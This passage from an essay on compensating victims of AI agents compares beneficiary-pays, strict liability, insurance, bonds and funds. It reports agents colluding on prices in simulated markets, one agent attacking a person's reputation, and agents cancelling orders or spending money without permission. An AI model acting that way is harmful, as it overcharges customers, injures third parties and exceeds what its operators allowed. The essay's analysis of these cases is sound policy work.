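Somebody would have to work out how much each beneficiary gained. Suppose one place came free in a $25 gym class. The woman who got in would have paid up to $35, and the stranger who should have got in would have paid up to $40. She gained $10 and the stranger lost $15, so if she owes only what she gained, the stranger is still $5 short. She could also reduce her payment to $1 by claiming she would have paid only $26, so it would be more sensible for the gym to give the stranger a place in the next class than to calculate a payment.

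Under the benefit-and-burden principle, Andrew would owe the stranger the whole $15, because he was using the agent for his own advantage. The woman would owe nothing, so nobody would need to ask her what the class was worth to her, though someone would still have to ask the stranger the same question.

Money is easier to measure. When somebody's agent wrongly sent $10,000 from the bakery's account to Tom, he gained exactly what the bakery lost. If the agent had split the money between Tom and five other people, their gains would still add up to $10,000, so there would be no surplus to share and each would return whatever they still had. If Tom received all the money but returns only $6,000 because he spent the rest on his holiday, the bakery is $4,000 short.

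The benefit-and-burden principle would make the agent's owner responsible for the full $10,000, assuming he uses the agent for his own benefit. The two principles could work together. Tom would return the $6,000, since he has no good reason to keep it, and the owner would pay the other $4,000. The bakery would be fully repaid, and Tom would be no worse off than before the mistake.

Suppose Tom had instead bought shares that are now worth $13,000. The apportionment rule would let him keep $3,000, because the bakery lost only $10,000. A court might let the bakery claim the shares themselves, which would leave Tom worse off than the rule would. The bakery could fairly argue that it should get the gain because its money was at risk, not Tom's.

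### Harms that enrich nobody

If nobody gained from an agent's harmful act, nobody owes anything as a beneficiary, however much the victim lost. MJ Rathbun's attack may have damaged Scott Shambaugh's reputation, but nobody else gained what he lost. An agent might also delete a photographer's archive and cost her $20,000 in future sales without making anyone a cent. Goodin and Barry accept that beneficiaries would owe nothing in such cases, but say the victim may still deserve compensation.

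Someone usually gains a little from any event that gets enough attention. Suppose whoever created the RATHBUN cryptocurrency made $5,000 from it. The creator would not have made that money without the attack, but it came from people who wanted to gamble on a news story. Goodin and Barry ask whether what the wrongdoer took from the victim has passed, directly or indirectly, to the beneficiary. Nothing has passed from Shambaugh to the coin's creator, so on their view the creator owes him nothing.

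Under the benefit-and-burden principle, the business that ran the agent would have to pay the photographer $20,000. The principle is harder to apply to Rathbun's operator, who has no known income from the agent.

Under the beneficiary pays principle, some of the people who need help most get the least, because serious injuries and deaths seldom make a bystander richer.

### Agents that learn to keep prices high

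Pricing agents can create large gains and losses that no one planned. Economists worry that agents working for competing sellers might learn to keep prices high, as a cartel would, without any human agreement.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested this with simple programs called Q-learning algorithms. Such a program keeps a score for each price it could charge in each situation and adjusts the score according to the profit it makes. In the basic version, two programs each chose from 15 prices and stored only the previous round's prices. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. The sellers' average profits ended up between 70% and 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. If one program cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually raised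 them again. The programs learned this by trial and error alone, which took about 850,000 rounds in a typical setting, so some people doubted that it would ever happen in a real market.

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, don't need all that practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two sellers an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each agent could see prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperating with anyone. In one version of the instructions, they also told the agents not to undermine profitability. In the other, they pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. They ran each version 21 times, for 300 rounds each time.

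Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, and the first led to profits close to a monopoly's. Some agents wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid a price war, which may be one reason. To check, the researchers returned to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then tended to charge more. In February 2026 they repeated the first version with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Each seller made an average profit of 27.19 a round, compared with 22.29 under competition.

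Other experiments from 2026 suggest that the effect depends heavily on how the agents are set up. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) used the same two sets of instructions with a cheaper Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first set and 29% with the second. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two agents told to care about future profits charged 22% more than the competitive price. The increase fell to 10% when one of them cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less information about its rival's past prices. With three agents told to care about future profits, the increase was 36%, but with four it was 11% and with five it was 3%.

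In a simulated market studied by Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, two sellers' agents kept prices high when they set a new price every round after seeing the full record of both sellers' prices. In the same market, prices drifted towards the competitive level when the agents revised their plans only every 25 or 50 rounds, using summaries of past results. So a shopkeeper could start overcharging her customers because of a setting whose effect she doesn't understand.

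All of these markets are simulations, but there is some evidence from real ones. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study of German petrol stations, in which Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu found that algorithmic pricing raised sellers' margins only when all the local competitors had adopted it.

### What an overcharging seller would owe

Suppose a shop buys headphones for $80 and would sell 1,100 pairs a month at the competitive price of $100. Its agent learns to charge $110, and sales fall to 1,000. The shop's profit rises from $22,000 to $30,000, so it gains $8,000. The 1,000 customers who still buy pay $10,000 more in total. The 100 who no longer buy also lose, because the headphones were worth more than $100 to them. If those values were spread evenly between $100 and $110, they lose about $5 each, or $500 in all. Together, the customers lose about $10,500.

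If the shop gives up its whole gain, its customers are still $2,500 short, because some of what they lost never reached the shop. It collected an extra $10,000 from the people who bought headphones, but lost the $20 profit it would have made on each of the 100 pairs it no longer sold. Nobody received that $2,000, or the $500 lost by the customers who didn't buy at the higher price. The gap can be much wider when prices rise further. In the market that Fish and colleagues simulated, their demand formula implies that moving from the competitive to the monopoly price would raise the two sellers' combined profit by about 23 a round and cost buyers about 39.

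Sharing out the $8,000 is awkward too. Each of the 1,000 buyers could get $8 back, but the 100 people who decided not to buy have no receipts, and nobody knows who they are.

Under the benefit-and-burden principle, the shop owes the full $10,500 and ends up $2,500 worse off than if it had charged $100. That gives it a much better reason to watch its agent than if it only had to give back its gains, because then it couldn't lose by letting the agent try and would profit whenever nobody noticed. Garra's experiment gives some support to charging for the harm. When he reduced the agents' payoffs by the damages they could expect to pay, prices under the first set of instructions fell close to the competitive level. A warning in the instructions had less effect.

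Applying either principle requires knowing what the competitive price would have been. The experimenters could calculate it because they wrote the rules of their markets, but a court would have to estimate it. Suppose it was really $103, and the shop would have sold 1,070 pairs at that price. Its gain would then be $5,390 instead of $8,000, so an error of 3% in the price changes the bill by about a third. A court would also have to decide whether to subtract any savings the software brought. Fisher (2025), writing for the American Antitrust Institute, notes evidence that landlords' pricing algorithms may make rents fall faster in a downturn. A tenant who overpaid $600 in a good year and saved $200 in a downturn would have lost $400 overall.

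The shop chose to use the agent and told it to make money, so it is more than a mere beneficiary. A competitor who sets her prices by hand is closer to being one. If she sees the others charging $110, raises her price from $100 to $108 and still sells 300 pairs, she gains $2,400. She chose to charge more but had no part in what the agents learned. She would owe nothing under the benefit-and-burden principle, because she runs no agent, but up to $2,400 under the beneficiary pays principle if somebody had wronged the buyers. If the petrol stations are typical, people like her may be rare, because one seller without an algorithm could be enough to keep prices down.

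It isn't clear that anyone wronged the buyers. Fish and colleagues point out that every seller might have acted in good faith. A cautious seller could even ask the model whether it would collude, as Fish and colleagues did with GPT-4, and get the answer that it would not. If nobody did wrong, the beneficiary pays principle gives the buyers no claim against the shop either, even though the shop gained $8,000 at their expense.

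The law probably won't let anyone recover the $8,000 unless they can show more than high prices. Competition law typically targets agreements between competitors, and Calvano and colleagues warned that programs that learn to cooperate without an agreement would escape it. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. The law of unjust enrichment probably won't help either, because the buyers agreed to pay $110 and got their headphones.

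Authorities have more grounds to act if the sellers shared information. The US Justice Department relied on information sharing in its case against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, and Keppo and colleagues think their results on unequal data support that approach. The department has also told companies to understand their own pricing systems. In May 2026 one of its officials, Daniel Glad, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But a shop could understand its agent, share nothing with competitors and still make the extra $8,000. It could probably keep the money as long as there was no agreement.

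## Would other ways of paying victims work better?

If the hotel gave up its $200, the rival shop would still be $1,300 short, and the photographer whose archive an agent deleted would get nothing. Both could get more under other rules. We can compare these rules by asking whether the victim gets the full loss back, whether harm becomes less likely, whether the right person pays, and how much the rule costs to run.

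A duty on beneficiaries does badly on most of these tests. The hotel loses only what it gained, but somebody has to find the hotel, work out what roses would have cost elsewhere and persuade the manager to pay, all to recover $200. The duty also does almost nothing to prevent future cancellations.

### Care and activity

People can make a risky activity less harmful by taking more care or by doing less of it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, calls these the level of care and the level of activity. A rule about who pays can affect both.

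Suppose the company in the earlier example, which rents its agent to 50,000 businesses and causes 200 accidents a year that each cost a stranger $1,500, could prevent 120 of them with a check that costs $100,000 a year. If the company has to pay for all the harm, it will add the check, because the check saves it $180,000 in payments. The other 80 accidents will cost it $120,000, so it will add $2.40 a year to each subscription. A business that gains only $2 a year from the agent after paying for it will then cancel. That is a good result, because the business's use of the agent costs strangers more than the business gains.

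If the company has to pay only when it is at fault, it will probably still add the check, because a court could call it careless for leaving out such a cheap precaution. But it will owe nothing for the other 80 accidents, so the subscription price won't include the $2.40, and more businesses will use the agent than should.

Suppose the law makes hotels pay instead. Every hotel that saved $200 hands it back, but the agent still causes 200 accidents a year because no hotel can repair it. If hotels had to pay more than they gained, some might refuse suspiciously cheap roses, but the wholesaler would sell them to somebody else. Making the beneficiary pay can, however, discourage wrongs committed to help a friend or relative. For example, a man would have less reason to use an agent to ruin a florist for the benefit of his sister's shop if she had to give up the profits.

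So charging people who profit can help when they profit from the agent's activity, as its customers and investors do, because they can buy or fund less of it. It doesn't help to charge the hotel, which profits from one accident and can't affect the next.

### Strict liability for the deployer or the developer

*The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022) explains that strict liability usually falls on someone who created a risk and also benefits economically from the activity. Because strict liability is hard on defendants, lawmakers often limit what victims can claim. The European Parliament's draft law of 2020, for example, would have capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and some financial losses. Under rules like this, victims who want more usually have to prove fault.

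Lawmakers also have to decide whether the deployer or the developer should pay. Economists often recommend the *least-cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that this will often be the developer, which controls the design, training and safeguards. But the florist decides which accounts her agent can use, and she may be the only person who knows that it should never touch other people's orders.

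If the florist pays the rival shop, she may be unable to recover much of the money from the AI company. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) notes that the business terms OpenAI and Anthropic issued in 2025 limit what they owe a customer to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. On similar terms, a florist who pays $50 a month could recover at most $600 of the $1,500. The company would pay for less than half of the harm, so it would have less reason to add the check. Letting the shop sue the company directly would avoid this, since the shop never agreed to those terms. The 2025 proposal for a single operator would at least spare the shop from working out which business to sue.

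*The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2021) objects that extending strict liability to AI would be too punitive and would discourage innovation. This objection isn't very persuasive if the cost is $2.40 a year for each business, because an agent whose benefits don't cover that cost does more harm than good. It is more persuasive for free software such as OpenClaw, whose volunteers have no paying subscribers to spread a large loss across.

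### Companies with nothing to lose

Strict liability also works only if the defendant has money. Suppose a trader sets up a company with $1,000 in the bank and has it run his trading agent. Every evening he moves the profits to his own account. Each year there is a 1% chance that the agent will do $500,000 of harm to strangers, an average of $5,000 a year. A $2,000-a-year safeguard would remove the risk.

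If the trader had to pay for all the harm, he would buy the safeguard. But the company can't lose more than $1,000, so the risk costs him only $10 a year on average, and he leaves the safeguard out. The economist Steven Shavell called this the *judgment-proof problem* in 1986. Business owners have long used companies with few assets to limit what they can lose. In a New York case from 1966, a taxi owner held shares in ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum $10,000 of insurance. A badly injured pedestrian tried to sue him personally, but the state's highest court held that splitting up the business this way was not enough to make him liable. AI agents make this easier, because a company can run one without owning physical assets such as cabs.

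The law could respond by making the people behind the company pay, but the amount matters. Suppose the trader has taken out $60,000 in profits before the agent causes the harm. If he only has to give up his gains, the victims get $61,000, including what the company has. His average cost rises to $610 a year, which is still much less than the safeguard costs. He will buy the safeguard only if an accident would cost him more than $200,000, which is 40% of the harm. So a rule that takes no more than each person gained, which seems right for the hotel, would be too lenient here.

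The trader chose this arrangement, so he is not a mere beneficiary. Passive investors in his company might be, and making one of them pay the whole $500,000 would be harsh. Under Hansmann and Kraakman's proportionate rule, each investor would pay less but still have a reason to ask about safeguards before investing. None of this works if the owners are anonymous or keep their money where courts can't reach it.

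### Compulsory insurance

Requiring liability insurance for every agent would avoid the need to find the owners afterwards. An insurer would charge the trader at least $5,000 a year without the safeguard and far less with it, so he would buy the safeguard. Xu (2026) describes a scheme of this kind in *The Agent Economy*, with premiums that depend on each agent's safety certificates and past performance. The insurer would pay the victim, then try to recover the money from anyone who was liable. Xu would start by holding each agent's human sponsor liable, and move gradually towards insurance and posted stakes.

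Trout and colleagues are optimistic that insurers can prevent harm as well as pay for it. Injury rates among American workers fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after the law made employers insure against accidents, and they give insurers' inspectors and safety engineers some of the credit. Machines and working practices also improved over those years, so it is hard to know how much the inspectors contributed. Insurance can also make people careless, a problem called *moral hazard*. A florist who knows that her insurer will pay may stop reading her agent's activity log. Insurers can reduce this risk by making her pay the first few hundred dollars of each claim. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that insurance carries a risk of moral hazard unless the law also ties liability to proper safeguards.

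The bigger obstacle is that insurers are not ready. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was "silent", meaning it came from older policies that neither mentioned nor excluded AI. Insurers have been removing this cover. Since January 2026 they have been able to add a standard exclusion for generative AI to general liability policies in many American states. Several large insurers also filed their own exclusions, and state regulators had approved more than 80% of such forms. Specialist AI policies offered limits of up to $50 million, but they were expensive, scarce and often narrow. The lead author works for a firm that develops standards for insuring AI and would gain from a larger market, but trade press reports from later in the year are consistent with the paper's account.

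In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a market still divided on AI, in which most insurers' policies did not mention it. The next month John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). By November exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies, and most businesses had not checked whether they were still covered, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). A florist could therefore have paid for liability insurance for years and find out only after the cancellation that her policy excludes her agent.

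Insurers have reasons to hesitate to cover AI agents. Li, an actuary, points out in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that agents behave unpredictably and leave thin records, which makes the risk hard to price. Three companies also supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a single defect could affect thousands of policyholders on the same day. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power and responded with layers of coverage. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government backs both layers.

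Even if liability insurance were widely available, the rival shop could still go unpaid. Liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is liable, so if the florist took proper care and the law requires fault, her insurer owes the shop nothing. Compulsory insurance would help victims like the shop only if the law also imposed strict liability.

### Money posted in advance

Hua and colleagues built a system that pays out without a court or an insurer. The company that runs an agent makes specific promises, for example that the agent will email only people on a list, and locks up money to back each promise. In their example, the company deposits 1 ether, a cryptocurrency, and promises to pay 0.1 ether for each violation. The software keeps a tamper-evident record of what the agent does. A user who thinks the agent broke a promise files a claim and posts a small bond, which she loses if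 she is wrong. An independent verifier then checks the record. If the company doesn't produce the record within three days, the user wins.

This costs less than a cent per session to run, but it misses many violations. Across three sets of test tasks, it caught 63.6% of the runs in which an agent had broken a rule and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the runs in which it hadn't. In simulated customer service it caught fewer than one in five violations, largely because customers gave permission in ordinary conversation, which the software couldn't check. When the researchers made agents record permissions in a fixed format, the overall detection rate rose to 79.8%.

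The rival shop could not use the system, because only someone registered as a party to the session can claim. The payout is also fixed in advance, whatever the victim lost. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that comes closer to what the shop needs. It is for agents whose actions affect several organisations, and it pays for harm that remains after an attempt to repair the damage. The system reduced uncompensated harm in tests, but Hua and colleagues note that the tests used artificial data and deliberately planted failures.

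Stakes also tie up a lot of money. If each of the 50,000 businesses had to post $1,500, they would set aside $75 million to cover losses of $300,000 a year. At 4% interest, that would cost them $3 million a year, ten times the losses. Insurance is much cheaper because the businesses share one pool. Stakes make more sense for an anonymous operator, whom nobody can sue and no insurer would accept. If MJ Rathbun's operator had needed to post $5,000 before the agent could publish anything, Scott Shambaugh might have been able to claim compensation from it.

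### A compensation fund

Many countries have schemes to pay people injured by untraceable or uninsured drivers. In Britain, insurers set up the Motor Insurers' Bureau in 1946 to do this. Every motor insurer must belong to it and contribute, so even careful drivers pay for it through their premiums. After paying a victim, the bureau can try to recover the money from an uninsured driver.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose something similar for AI, modelled on the schemes that protect customers when a bank fails. Their guarantee schemes would pay victims when nobody could have foreseen the harm, or when a lawsuit would be too complicated or expensive. The AI industry would provide some or all of the money. Such a fund could cover every kind of case where the law now leaves an agent's victim unpaid, including cases where everybody took care.

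The levy need not cost much. Suppose the victim can find nobody both liable and able to pay in one of every ten accidents. For the company with 50,000 customers, that means 20 victims and $30,000 a year, or 60 cents for each business. If administration added 18 cents for every dollar, about what it cost to recover money for Madoff's victims, the levy would be 71 cents.

Haykel describes two American funds that work on a larger scale. One has paid more than $4 billion to people injured by vaccines since the 1980s, without requiring them to prove fault. The other pays for damage from oil spills when the responsible company can't or won't, then seeks repayment from the company. The oil fund is the better model for agents, because a company that expects the fund to seek repayment still has a reason to be careful. If the fund simply paid every claim, developers might spend less on safety. If joining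 were voluntary, developers with the safest agents would stay out to avoid subsidising the others.

Vaccines and oil spills also cause fairly familiar kinds of harm, whereas an agent might do almost anything. Haykel suggests starting with a narrow pilot that covers, for example, unauthorised payments above a minimum amount by financial agents. The minimum would probably exclude the *Washington Post* reporter whose agent spent $31.43 on eggs without his permission.

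Fraud would be another worry. A failing shop could use an anonymous agent to cancel its own order, then claim $1,500 from the fund. The Motor Insurers' Bureau faces the same risk, and it normally refuses to pay for property damage caused by an untraced vehicle unless the crash also seriously injured someone. An AI fund could hardly copy that rule, because most of the harm would be financial. It could require independent records instead, but some honest victims wouldn't have them.

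### Leaving the loss with the victim

Courts already leave the loss with the victim if nobody was at fault. Victims who were partly to blame may also get nothing. Suppose an agent exploits a flaw in the wholesaler's software and costs it $10,000, and a court decides that the wholesaler and the agent's owner were equally at fault. By Haykel's count, the wholesaler would recover $5,000 in 35 American states. It would recover nothing in ten others, which deny compensation to anyone who bears half the blame. It would also recover nothing in another four states and the District of Columbia, which deny compensation to anyone who bears even a small share.

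A Californian bill from 2025, SB 813, would have protected developers further by giving those who passed a private safety audit a defence against claims for injury and property damage. Haykel suggests a compromise in which certified developers would be immune from claims by their own customers but not from claims by strangers, who never chose to use the agent.

Leaving losses where they fall costs nothing to run, and it gives wholesalers and gyms a reason to fix their software. By Fletcher's reasoning, it is also fair between businesses that all use agents. But the rival shop had no software to fix, and if it insured against lost orders, it would be paying premiums because the florist wanted an agent.

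The table shows how the rival shop would fare under each rule if the florist had been careful.

| Rule | What the shop gets | Effect on later accidents | Who pays in the end | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on beneficiaries | At most $200 | Almost none | The hotel | High for the sum involved |
| Strict liability | $1,500, if the defendant has it | More care and less use | The agent's users, through its price, if the company is liable | Moderate |
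| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | $1,500 | More care and less use, if premiums reflect safety | The agent's users, through premiums | Moderate, once insurers can price the risk |
| Posted stakes | A fixed sum, if outsiders can claim | More care, up to the size of the stake | The operator | Cheap claims, but a lot of idle money |
| Compensation fund | Up to $1,500 | Little, unless unsafe agents pay a higher levy | Everyone who pays the levy | Low for each payer |
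| No compensation | Nothing | More care by victims only | The shop | Nothing |

### Is a levy the beneficiary pays principle for a group?

Somebody has to pay for a fund, and the obvious candidates are the firms that sell agents and the people who use them. Both groups gain from agents, so one could say that a levy on them applies the beneficiary pays principle to them collectively.

This has some merit, because agents do harm that nobody notices, so any business that uses one or competes with people who do may have gained from a wrong without knowing it. A levy might be a rough version of Goodin and Barry's suggestion that people who may have gained from a wrong pay in proportion to the chance that they did. It also avoids the worst practical problems of the principle, because nobody has to trace the hotel or ask the woman in the pilates queue what her place was worth. Butt himself is more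 comfortable asking groups to pay than asking individuals. And a fund treats victims alike, whereas a duty on each beneficiary would help the shop whose roses went to a hotel but not the shop whose roses wilted.

But the levy falls on the wrong people if its purpose is to collect the gains from wrongs. A florist whose agent has never hurt anyone or made her any money would pay it. The hotel, which got $200 from a cancelled order, would pay nothing unless it also used an agent. The amount would depend on how much harm the fund expects to cover, not on what anyone gained, so some people would pay more than they received from a wrong, which Butt's limits rule out. The levy also breaks the link that Bazargan-Forward thinks essential, because the hotel would no longer owe anything to this shop in particular.

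The benefit-and-burden principle explains the levy much better, because it doesn't require anyone to have gained from a particular accident.

A levy that followed the beneficiary pays principle more closely would have to fall on buyers like the hotel. Suppose the wholesaler resells 1,000 cancelled orders a year, and agents wrongly cancelled four of them, costing the original buyers $1,500 each. A $6 charge on every resold order would repay those four buyers in full, and nobody would have to find out which resales came from wrongful cancellations. But 996 of the 1,000 new buyers would pay the charge even though their bargains didn't come from a wrongful cancellation, and the hotel would keep $194 of its gain.
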